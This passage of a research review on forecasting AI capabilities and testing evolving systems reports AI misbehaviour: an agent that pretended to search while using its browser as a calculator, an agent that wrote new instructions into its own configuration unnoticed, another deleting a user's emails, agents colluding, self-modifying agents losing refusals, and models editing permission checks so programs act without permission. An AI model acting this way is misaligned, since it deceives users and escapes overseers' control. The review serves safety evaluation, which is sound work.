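$$\text{lead in months}=\frac{\text{index score}-\text{trend score}}{\text{monthly rise in the trend}}$$

If the trend rises two points a month, a model 14 points above it is seven months ahead. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected its score in about November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models were therefore probably ahead of the trend, though the size of Mythos Preview's lead is quite uncertain.

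Some early comparisons found no clear difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because some testers had used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Another reason was that many of the benchmarks were nearly *saturated*, meaning that the best models were close to the highest possible score. Suppose one model has an ability of 3 and another has 5, and each model's score is $\sigma(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})$. On an easy test with a difficulty of 0, they score 95% and 99%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. On a harder test with a difficulty of 4, they score 27% and 73%.

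Newer and harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, made the gap visible, but they came out after the first comparisons, so a forecaster working before Mythos Preview's release could not have used them. A trend based on the older tests would have flattened near the maximum score just as models were becoming much better at writing exploits. The index also can't show where Mythos Preview's skills came from, which is disputed.

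Epoch AI reached a less certain conclusion about finding weaknesses than about exploiting them. No unsaturated public benchmark measured the ability to find them, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious weaknesses that 21 organisations had disclosed. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. These counts depend on effort as well as skill. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find weaknesses. Searching 3.6 times as much with equally good tools could produce the May increase.

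Other evidence on discovery is mixed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. In the heavily checked software curl, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. An internal Anthropic benchmark comes closer to a controlled comparison, because models have to find weaknesses before exploiting them. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of its tests and the company's Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, but the score also depends on exploitation. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which weaknesses are serious.

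### Skills with and without a benchmark

For an untargeted skill that already has a good benchmark, a trend can give developers a range of dates for preparing safeguards and repeating their tests. The benchmark must be easy enough that current models score above zero and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Mythos Preview arrived months ahead of both the Cybench forecast and Epoch AI's trend. Both misses involve the same model and overlapping tests, so they are not independent. Still, a developer who had planned to have safeguards ready by the central date would have been late in both cases, so planning for the early end of the range is safer.

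Forecasters cannot extrapolate scores for a skill that has no benchmark. A general index can support a prediction that models will improve at many things, but estimating the weights that connect the index to a particular skill requires scores for that skill. Before OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to ride boxes, for example, nobody had box-riding scores to plot. A rising trend in the seekers' wins would have shown that they were improving, but not that they were about to move in a way the designers had not anticipated.

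Researchers can close this gap quickly once someone thinks of the skill and writes a test for it. Many older models are still available, so researchers can test them and reconstruct the trend they would have seen had they tested earlier. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave much the same curves as their full set of 47. Collecting the missing scores may therefore take much less time than working out which skill to test.

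## Forecasts from signs inside a training run

Forecasters can't extrapolate benchmark scores while every model does no better than chance. But a developer can also study the model itself. It can train a copy on the skill to see how close the model is to learning it, look inside the network for structures the skill needs, or send the model thousands of requests and measure how likely a rare response is. Researchers have made forecasts in all three ways and compared them with what happened.

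### Fine-tuning as a preview

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of one task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this makes a skill appear earlier. A model may score at chance when its prompt contains a few worked examples, but better than chance after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models show the skill.

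They measured how advanced a model was by its pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting text. A lower loss means a better model. When they plotted test scores against loss, the scores stayed flat and then began to rise at an elbow:

$$\text{score}=A\cdot\max(E-L,\,0)+B$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $B$ is the score before the skill appears, $A$ is how steeply the score then rises, and $E$ is the loss at the elbow. The elbow depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

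$$E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

The forecaster fine-tunes several weak checkpoints on different amounts of data and fits all the constants to the resulting scores. The forecaster then sets $D$ to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to calculate the loss at which the skill should appear without fine-tuning.

Suppose $k$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ is 1 and $C$ is 1.6. The elbow is at a loss of 2.03 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 1.91 with 500, and 1.68 with five examples in the prompt. A developer whose best model has reached a loss of 1.85 can observe the first two elbows and others between them, then calculate where the last one should be.

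Snell and colleagues tested the law on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true elbows. On all four tests, the central forecast was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true elbow. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

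| Test | Task | How much more compute the skill needed than the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still weaker models failed, and on GSM8K one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded. A developer trying to forecast a new skill wouldn't know whether its models were already advanced enough to do so reliably. The fourfold lead is also much shorter than the thousandfold lead OpenAI has reported for skills that small models already show.

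Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest model in the series had 70 billion parameters. The predicted point of emergence was only about 0.15 nats beyond that model, so a forecast could be within 0.1 nats, close enough to count as a success, and still be far off in model size.

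The method assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which may not hold across architectures or training methods. Fine-tuning may also reveal less about tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to agents. Another drawback is that forecasting a dangerous capability, such as exploit writing, would require a developer to collect examples of exploits and train a weaker model to write them.

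### A circuit that forms before the skill

Some skills depend on a particular structure inside the network, and part of that structure may form early. The best-studied case is the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Attention heads are the components of a language model that control how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor".

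*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the process into steps. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer gives each token a record of the token before it, so in "Dr Okafor", "Okafor" carries the record "Dr". When "Dr" appears again, the induction head finds the token whose record is "Dr" and copies it. The induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works, so the formation of the previous-token head is a natural *precursor*, a measurable change that comes before a capability shows in behaviour.

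Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the training settings alone predict roughly when induction heads form:

$$N\approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens the model has read by then, $B$ is the number of passages in each training update, and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't be used to predict which runs will be early or late.

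Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, forecast the emergence of a skill in individual training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. An alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. A network counted as having learned to use repetition when repetition improved its predictions by at least 2 nats at two consecutive checks.

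The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training, and runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired the skill earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came after the skill had appeared. A high correlation alone therefore does not show that a forecast gives useful warning.

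Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, then tested it on the other 15. In three further tests, Howe fixed the rule before starting the new runs.

| Test | Change from the original runs | Runs inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | None | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
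| Third blind test, with a revised rule | Different learning rate | 5 of 5 |

The original rule added a fixed number of steps to the time of the alarm. It passed two blind tests because those changes happened not to alter the pace of training much. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, the gap between the alarm and the skill grew 2.27 times. Halving the number of passages per update stretched it 2.35 times. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the skill, and replaced the fixed gap with a multiple:

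$$t_{\text{skill}}\approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

An alarm at step 5,000 now gives a forecast of step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. Only the third blind test used this rule. The interval was right in all five runs, but an interval that is right only 55% of the time could also produce that result. Howe has no established explanation for the 84% figure, so it may differ for other skills or networks.

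### False alarms in blocked runs

A forecaster also needs to know how often the alarm goes off when the skill never develops. Howe prevented the skill from developing in some training runs, either by removing all repetition from the language or by giving the network only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of the first 18 of these runs.

That doesn't establish a false-alarm rate of zero. If each blocked run has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of seeing none in 18 runs is

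$$(1-p)^{18}$$

This is still about 5% when $p$ is 15%. At 95% confidence, the result therefore allows a true rate of up to about 15%.

Even this limit applies only to blocked runs of the same kind. Howe next designed a language in which the previous token helps with ordinary predictions, so that previous-token heads would form whether or not the network could learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. Howe then required both a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same check. This combined rule gave no false alarms in those ten runs and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs that did learn the skill. It also gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs in the study, which lowers the limit to about 9%, but that figure pools quite different kinds of run.

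Several of Howe's other predictions failed. Howe expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition in the original language, but they did not. In a separate set of small networks that learned arithmetic, no alarm worked at a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Some networks that would never acquire the skill showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to acquire it.

The order of events does hold in larger models. Howe examined public checkpoints from three model families and found that the precursor appeared before the skill in each. OLMo-2, for example, had the precursor but not the skill after training on a billion tokens. But Howe's checkpoints included only one run per combination of settings, so they can't be used to test whether the alarm predicts differences between runs.

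Baherwani and colleagues provide evidence that attention patterns cause the skill. They took the patterns from the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the previous checkpoint, which recovered most of the missing performance. In their experiments, though, the patterns and the skill appeared together, so the patterns would not have helped forecast the skill.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports similar sequences for other skills. In one type of language model, attention to sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test rose, and suppressing it delayed the improvement. But the review describes nearly all such evidence as retrospective, because researchers study the finished circuit and then search older checkpoints for its beginnings. Howe's blind tests provide stronger evidence, but only for one skill in very small networks. A precursor may also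 be specific to one way of training, since networks with identical outputs can differ internally, as the two Skull networks did.

### Rare behaviour across many more queries

A model may behave well in a test of 1,000 requests and badly once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that risk from the small test. They use each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it will show the behaviour. This can be well above zero even if the model refuses almost every time. The forecast takes five steps:

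1. Collect requests of the kind the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each one, for example by sampling many responses.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

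The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million ($10^{-6}$) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-4}$. On a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in requests, from 6 to 4 to 2.67 to 1.78. The riskiest request in 100,000 would have a chance of $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%.

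Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

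Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of that answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and searched them for key words, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of succeeding. Their largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude. The researchers also assumed that the test requests resembled those made in actual use, but attackers may change their requests once they see what works.

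Later work shows that these estimates depend heavily on the choice of requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate a request's probability, but found that a harmless rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, likewise treat each estimate as valid only for the stated distribution of prompts.

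OpenAI avoids the problem of choosing requests by replaying real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared the rates with those after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But one behaviour of GPT-5.4 was forecast to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 and actually occurred 35.2 times. For that model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, although they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

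Both approaches study a finished model that can already produce the behaviour and estimate how often it will, so neither forecasts whether a model will learn a new skill. If a model cannot write a working exploit, its results don't help predict whether the next model will be able to.

### Skills nobody has named

All these forecasts require someone to name the capability first. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task and a test to score the model's performance. An alarm based on the model's internals needs a known precursor, which Howe says most worrying capabilities lack. A rare-behaviour forecast needs a rule for deciding whether each response shows the behaviour. The clearest results also concern the simplest case, a two-layer network learning to continue a repeated pattern.

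Pretraining loss might serve as a general indicator of when capabilities will appear. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that researchers could link classes of capability, such as strategic planning, to the loss at which they tend to appear, and so turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns". Researchers would still have to name the classes and measure the threshold for each. Snell and colleagues found that performance on different tasks starts to improve at different losses, so researchers can't tell from a model's loss alone which skills it is close to gaining.

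Some techniques find changes that nobody specified in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes POLCA, which groups training examples whose errors fall in similar ways over time. It has found concepts that models learned abruptly while their overall loss showed nothing unusual. Another technique tracks the complexity of each attention head, and researchers used it to discover an undocumented circuit in a two-layer network. Both detect changes only after they have happened. POLCA also needs examples that reflect the new concept, and there may be none for a skill that combines several ordinary ones.

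A general alarm would have to ignore the many internal changes that don't lead to a new skill. Howe tried a measure of a network's internal activity that needed no labelled data. It seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning of *grokking*, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. On new runs, it also went off in networks that never generalised, and it turned out to detect mostly Howe's own changes to the training. An alarm that detects only sudden internal changes could also miss a new skill, because gradual changes in many attention heads can add up to an abrupt change in behaviour.

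The best evidence that a search can find misbehaviour nobody has listed in advance comes from OpenAI's replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have revealed "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1's release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The search worked without a description of this behaviour, but it required replies in which the behaviour occurred. Because OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it ran the test, and the behaviour was fairly common, the result is weak evidence that a search would find rarer, unexpected behaviours.

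Signs inside a training run could still help a developer decide when to test for new capabilities. If many attention heads changed within a short period, the developer could save extra checkpoints from that period and test them first, but the testers would have to work out which capabilities to look for.

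## Why one safety test does not cover an open-ended system

A developer who tests a checkpoint and finds no dangerous capability needs to know how long that result will remain valid. If the model and everything around it stay the same, only better elicitation should change the result. But if the system keeps rewriting its code, storing memories or inventing its own tasks, the version in use will soon differ from the one the developer tested.

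### Creativity at the cost of control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that designers of open-ended search give up some control in return for creativity. The reward is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good, and the agents that emerge may also pursue goals of their own. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, but humans mostly pursue things that used to serve those ends, such as rich food, even when these now harm them.

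Ecoffet and colleagues name several problems that follow from this indirectness. Small early differences may send two runs in different directions, which they suggest measuring by stopping a search partway, copying it, and continuing each copy with a different random seed. Another problem is finding good candidates without trying a catastrophic one, such as a robot controller that has to crash the robot to learn. A search that invents new kinds of network may also produce some that existing tools can't explain, and an agent developed in simulation may fail in the real world.

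The historical evidence on control is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they acknowledge that open-ended search may have large-scale regularities that designers could predict and use.

### A certificate that expires

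Sheth and colleagues express the safety problem as a formula. Let $M_t$ be what an observer knows at time $t$, and let $h(A_{t'})\geq 0$ be the harm from a later output $A_{t'}$. The observer's estimate of the risk is

$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'})\mid M_t]$$

The output counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails if

$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\quad R_t(A_{t'})\leq\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon$$

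At a given time, one future output of an open-ended system may look safe enough while a later one does not. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of serious harm, and an evaluator estimates the risk at 0.5% for next month's version of a system and 3% for next year's. Only next month's version is below the threshold, so its safety certificate should not cover next year's.

Both estimates in this formula use what the observer knows at time $t$. The evaluator in the example can already see that next year's version is too risky, and could simply put an expiry date on the certificate. A more worrying failure occurs when the later output also looks safe at first, and the evaluator discovers the danger only at some later time $s$:

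$$R_t(A_{t^*})\leq\epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_s(A_{t^*})>\epsilon, \qquad t<s\leq t^*$$

A good forecaster will rarely have to raise a low estimate sharply. If an evaluator makes accurate probability estimates and updates them correctly on new evidence, the later estimates must average out to the present one. An estimate of 1% can therefore rise to 20% in at most one case in 20. If an evaluator's estimates rise that sharply more often, the forecasting method is poor. But nobody has shown that evaluators can make such accurate estimates for outputs unlike any they have seen.

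### Unpredictable outputs and predictable risk

The definition of open-endedness concerns how well an observer predicts outputs, not how harmful they are, so neither kind of failure follows from it. Sheth and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a parallel argument about alignment can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone.

A system might first choose among ten equally likely designs, one of which is dangerous, and later among 1,000 equally likely designs, 100 of which are dangerous. The chance of guessing the next design would fall from 10% to 0.1%, but the chance that it is dangerous would stay at 10%. This risk could also rise or fall as the system becomes more novel, and an evaluator would need evidence about harm to know which.

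The learnability half of the definition is more encouraging, because it requires forecasts to improve for an observer who keeps watching. The definition is therefore as much a reason to forecast repeatedly as a reason for alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that repeated forecasts will be good enough. Suppose an evaluator can tolerate an expected error of 50. If the error in predicting output $T$ from the first $t$ outputs is $T-t$, the evaluator can always forecast 50 outputs ahead. If the error is $T^2-t^2$, as in the earlier example, the evaluator can forecast two outputs ahead at output 10, one ahead at output 20, and none from output 25 onwards. Both systems are open-ended, so an evaluator can't conclude from the definition alone whether retesting will keep up.

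### The case for building such systems

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI will have to be open-ended. It must discover things that people don't know. They think it's unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect a dataset in advance that teaches this, because people seldom record the whole process of discovery. The system would have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do. They also expect people to need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies develop new institutions.

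An open-ended system doesn't necessarily have to act freely in the world while it learns. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, ran their hyperagents in isolated containers without general internet access and logged every code change. This containment limits harm without requiring a forecast of the system's capabilities, though they warn that it may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable.

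Hughes and colleagues treat safety as part of the design. By their definition, a system is no longer open-ended once people can't understand what it produces, because its output is no longer learnable. They want systems that explain their outputs, alert people to unexpected and important ones, and accept direction. They concede that nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

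One way to direct an open-ended search is to restrict what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues suggest guiding the search with language models, because they have learned from human data what people tend to find interesting. Sheth and colleagues propose keeping the search near behaviour already known to be safe, or limiting how much each output may differ from the last. Limiting each step mainly gives evaluators more time, because many small steps can still add up to a large change. Models are also imperfect judges of what is interesting. In the automated version of Picbreeder, the model filled several archives with pictures of soda cans. A model may also fail to recognise a danger.

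### Measured drift in self-improving agents

Several recent experiments measured how agents' behaviour changed as they learned. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they updated their memory, workflow or model. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a coding tool, then gave it rounds of easy problems that it could solve without the tool. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared personal assistants that could change their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise similar assistants that could not.

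| Experiment | Measure | Before, or without changes | After, or with changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Easy problems (Han and colleagues) | Tool use on hard problems | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| Assistants (Das and colleagues) | Unsafe results, all candidate tasks | 24.3% | 32.2% |
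| Assistants (Das and colleagues) | Tasks completed, selected tests | 35.7% | 47.2% |

Das and colleagues found that the changing assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed ones failed none. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had used a program to search for tests that only the changing assistant failed. A fairer comparison covers all 3,435 candidate tasks, on which the changing assistants failed 1,105 times and the fixed ones 833 times. These tasks also came from a search for failures, so neither figure shows how often the assistants would fail in ordinary use.

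Shao and colleagues found that safety declined at different speeds in the agents they tested. When models trained themselves on tasks the models had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for 50 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. It had given an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning of this. Each test used only ten queries, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

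In other cases, a forecaster could have predicted the direction of the drift. Han and colleagues put eight agents in a game in which colluding earned them more only if enough of them joined in. Collusion spread when it required two or four agents, but early failures discouraged it when it required six or eight. A forecaster could have expected this pattern from the payoffs alone, even if nobody could have predicted each agent's choices.

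Drift is not inevitable either. *SAHOO* (2026) reports consistent gains in quality with stable alignment on three types of task, using a system that monitored drift and enforced constraints. Shao and colleagues had less success with simple remedies. Telling the memory agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

These experiments show that an agent's behaviour can change substantially after a test, even when nobody retrains the underlying model. None of them shows an agent acquiring a new dangerous capability. Refusal rates measure an agent's willingness to do a task, not its ability, and Han and colleagues' measure of "alignment" in the first experiment captured only a habit of using a tool.

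### Passing every test and then failing

The experiment closest to a one-time certificate is in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the developers of the hyperagents. Language models repeatedly edited programs that must check for permission before acting. The models tried to make the programs cheaper to run, and each new version had to pass a full set of tests.

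A program could save money by remembering a permission and checking it again only when the permission's version number changed. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing that number. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 now acted without permission, although they had passed all the earlier tests. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone. The original, slower programs and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

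The editors had a fixed objective, so a safety certificate can become invalid even without open-ended search. The programs did not change when they became unsafe. The failure came from combining an earlier optimisation with a new rule.

Old test results can then keep an unsafe program in use. A second experiment used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code to manage an archive of programs. When programs were chosen by their old scores, 22 of 48 runs kept an unsafe one, although every affected archive contained a correct one. Retesting the archive and continuing the search reduced this to none on the main tests and three on an independent set. In the main study, full testing with a safe fallback left every final program correct and still cut average running costs by more than 43%, excluding the cost of the tests.

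Retesting can miss a loss of protection that has not yet caused harm. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents with several overlapping safety rules. Deleting one rule often changed nothing that a test could detect, because another rule still prevented the harm. One agent that had lost rules in this way misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% after they switched it to a weaker model. To detect the loss earlier, testers would have to remove the remaining rules one at a time and see what happened.

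Errors also accumulate over many rounds of testing. If a test wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes, and a system proposes 100 of them independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states two requirements for a system that keeps changing indefinitely:

$$\sum_n \delta_n<\infty, \qquad \sum_n \mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty$$

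Here $\delta_n$ is the chance that the test accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is the chance that it accepts a beneficial one. The first condition keeps the total risk bounded, and the second lets improvement continue without end. A constant error rate of 1% violates the first condition, so the test must become stricter over time. If it tightens too quickly, it will also block nearly all improvements. The paper proves that some kinds of test can't meet both conditions and describes others that can.

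### Systems between fixed and open-ended

Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, and describe recent incidents with AI agents as precursors. In one, an agent running on OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after the software shortened the agent's working memory and dropped an instruction to ask before acting. The same failure could happen to an agent that never learns anything, so it is weak evidence about open-ended systems.

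Another reported incident, in which an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, fits the argument better. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. A safety test run before the first edit would have evaluated an agent with different instructions. But the incident doesn't show that the agent's outputs kept becoming harder to predict, which the definition of open-endedness requires.

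The argument that safety certificates expire holds for today's systems and does not depend on the stronger claims about endless novelty. A safety result applies to a particular combination of model, code, memory, tools and surroundings, and a change to any of these can invalidate it. The claim that the risks become unforeseeable has much less support. Many of the failures had causes that an evaluator could have looked for, such as high ratings for refunds or a permission that the program no longer checked each time. But Shao and colleagues found the link to refunds by reading the logs after the agent had failed, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the new permission rule themselves. Neither experiment measured how often an evaluator would find such a cause beforehand.

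## Testing for dangerous capabilities that no one listed

A safety result applies to one version of a system, so developers of a changing system have to keep testing it. Repeating the old tests won't reveal a skill that none of them measures. Nobody can test for every possible skill, but developers can choose what to test, when, on which agents and with how much effort. These choices affect how likely developers are to notice an unexpected skill.

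### The parts of a test

A dangerous-capability test has five parts, which a simulated attack on a company can illustrate:

1. **Threat.** Testers describe how someone could use the model to cause severe harm. For example, a criminal who has access to one computer in a company might use an AI agent to take over the whole network.
2. **Task.** They build a safe substitute for the harm, such as a simulated network with realistic weaknesses.
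3. **Elicitation.** They give the model the instructions, tools and computing time that the criminal could supply.
4. **Score.** They count the steps the model completes, or the share of attempts in which it takes over the network.
5. **Threshold.** They decide beforehand what score will make the developer add safeguards, test further or stop.

The threshold has to leave room for a model to improve before the next test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. It also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a developer considers an agent dangerous once it completes 20% of simulated attacks, and success rates could double between assessments, the alert threshold has to be 10% or lower.

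Even for a listed danger, measuring only what a model knows may not be enough. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. It measured what each model knew, how well it resisted a persistent user, and how usable its harmful answers were. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the models that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they complied.

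If nobody has thought of a dangerous capability, testers have no task or threshold for it. They have to rely on tasks broad enough for the capability to appear anyway.

### Tasks that combine many skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both narrow and broad tests of hacking. In its narrow capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these challenges test particular skills in isolation, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across several computers.

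AISI therefore also built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for longer attacks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview could not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. AISI warns against concluding that the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck on the parts of the range that involved ordinary computer systems. A broad task can show whether a model can combine its skills, but testers need narrower tests to identify which skill it lacks.

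AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

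Broad tasks can reveal a skill that nobody listed if testers score what an agent achieves without prescribing its method. Testers can then read the records of successful attempts to see how the agent succeeded. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, for example, a tester who noticed seekers getting into closed shelters could have watched them do it and discovered that they were riding boxes.

AISI's ranges test a broad set of skills, but only within hacking. An agent that was unexpectedly good at persuasion could not use that skill in a network with no people. To find capabilities outside hacking, testers would need tasks in other settings, such as negotiations, business decisions or work alongside other agents. They could also investigate any task on which a model does far better than they would expect from its general scores.

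### How hard to try

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to that limit, and AISI expects it would do better with more tokens. A failure at 100 million tokens therefore doesn't show that the model would fail at 200 million.

To compare models over time, AISI uses a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long human experts would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI acknowledges that the small budget and a simple scaffold understate what models can do, but without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with the limit, and at all six without it.

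A small fixed budget is useful for measuring a trend, but a developer who wants to rule out a danger also has to test with as much help as an attacker could provide. Several kinds of help can raise a score:

- **More attempts.** If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it about a 65% chance of at least one success. This helps an attacker who can recognise the successful attempt, as someone testing an exploit usually can.
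- **Better tools.** A better scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified.
- **Fine-tuning.** As Snell and colleagues found, training on a few hundred examples can bring out a skill that a model does not show when prompted.
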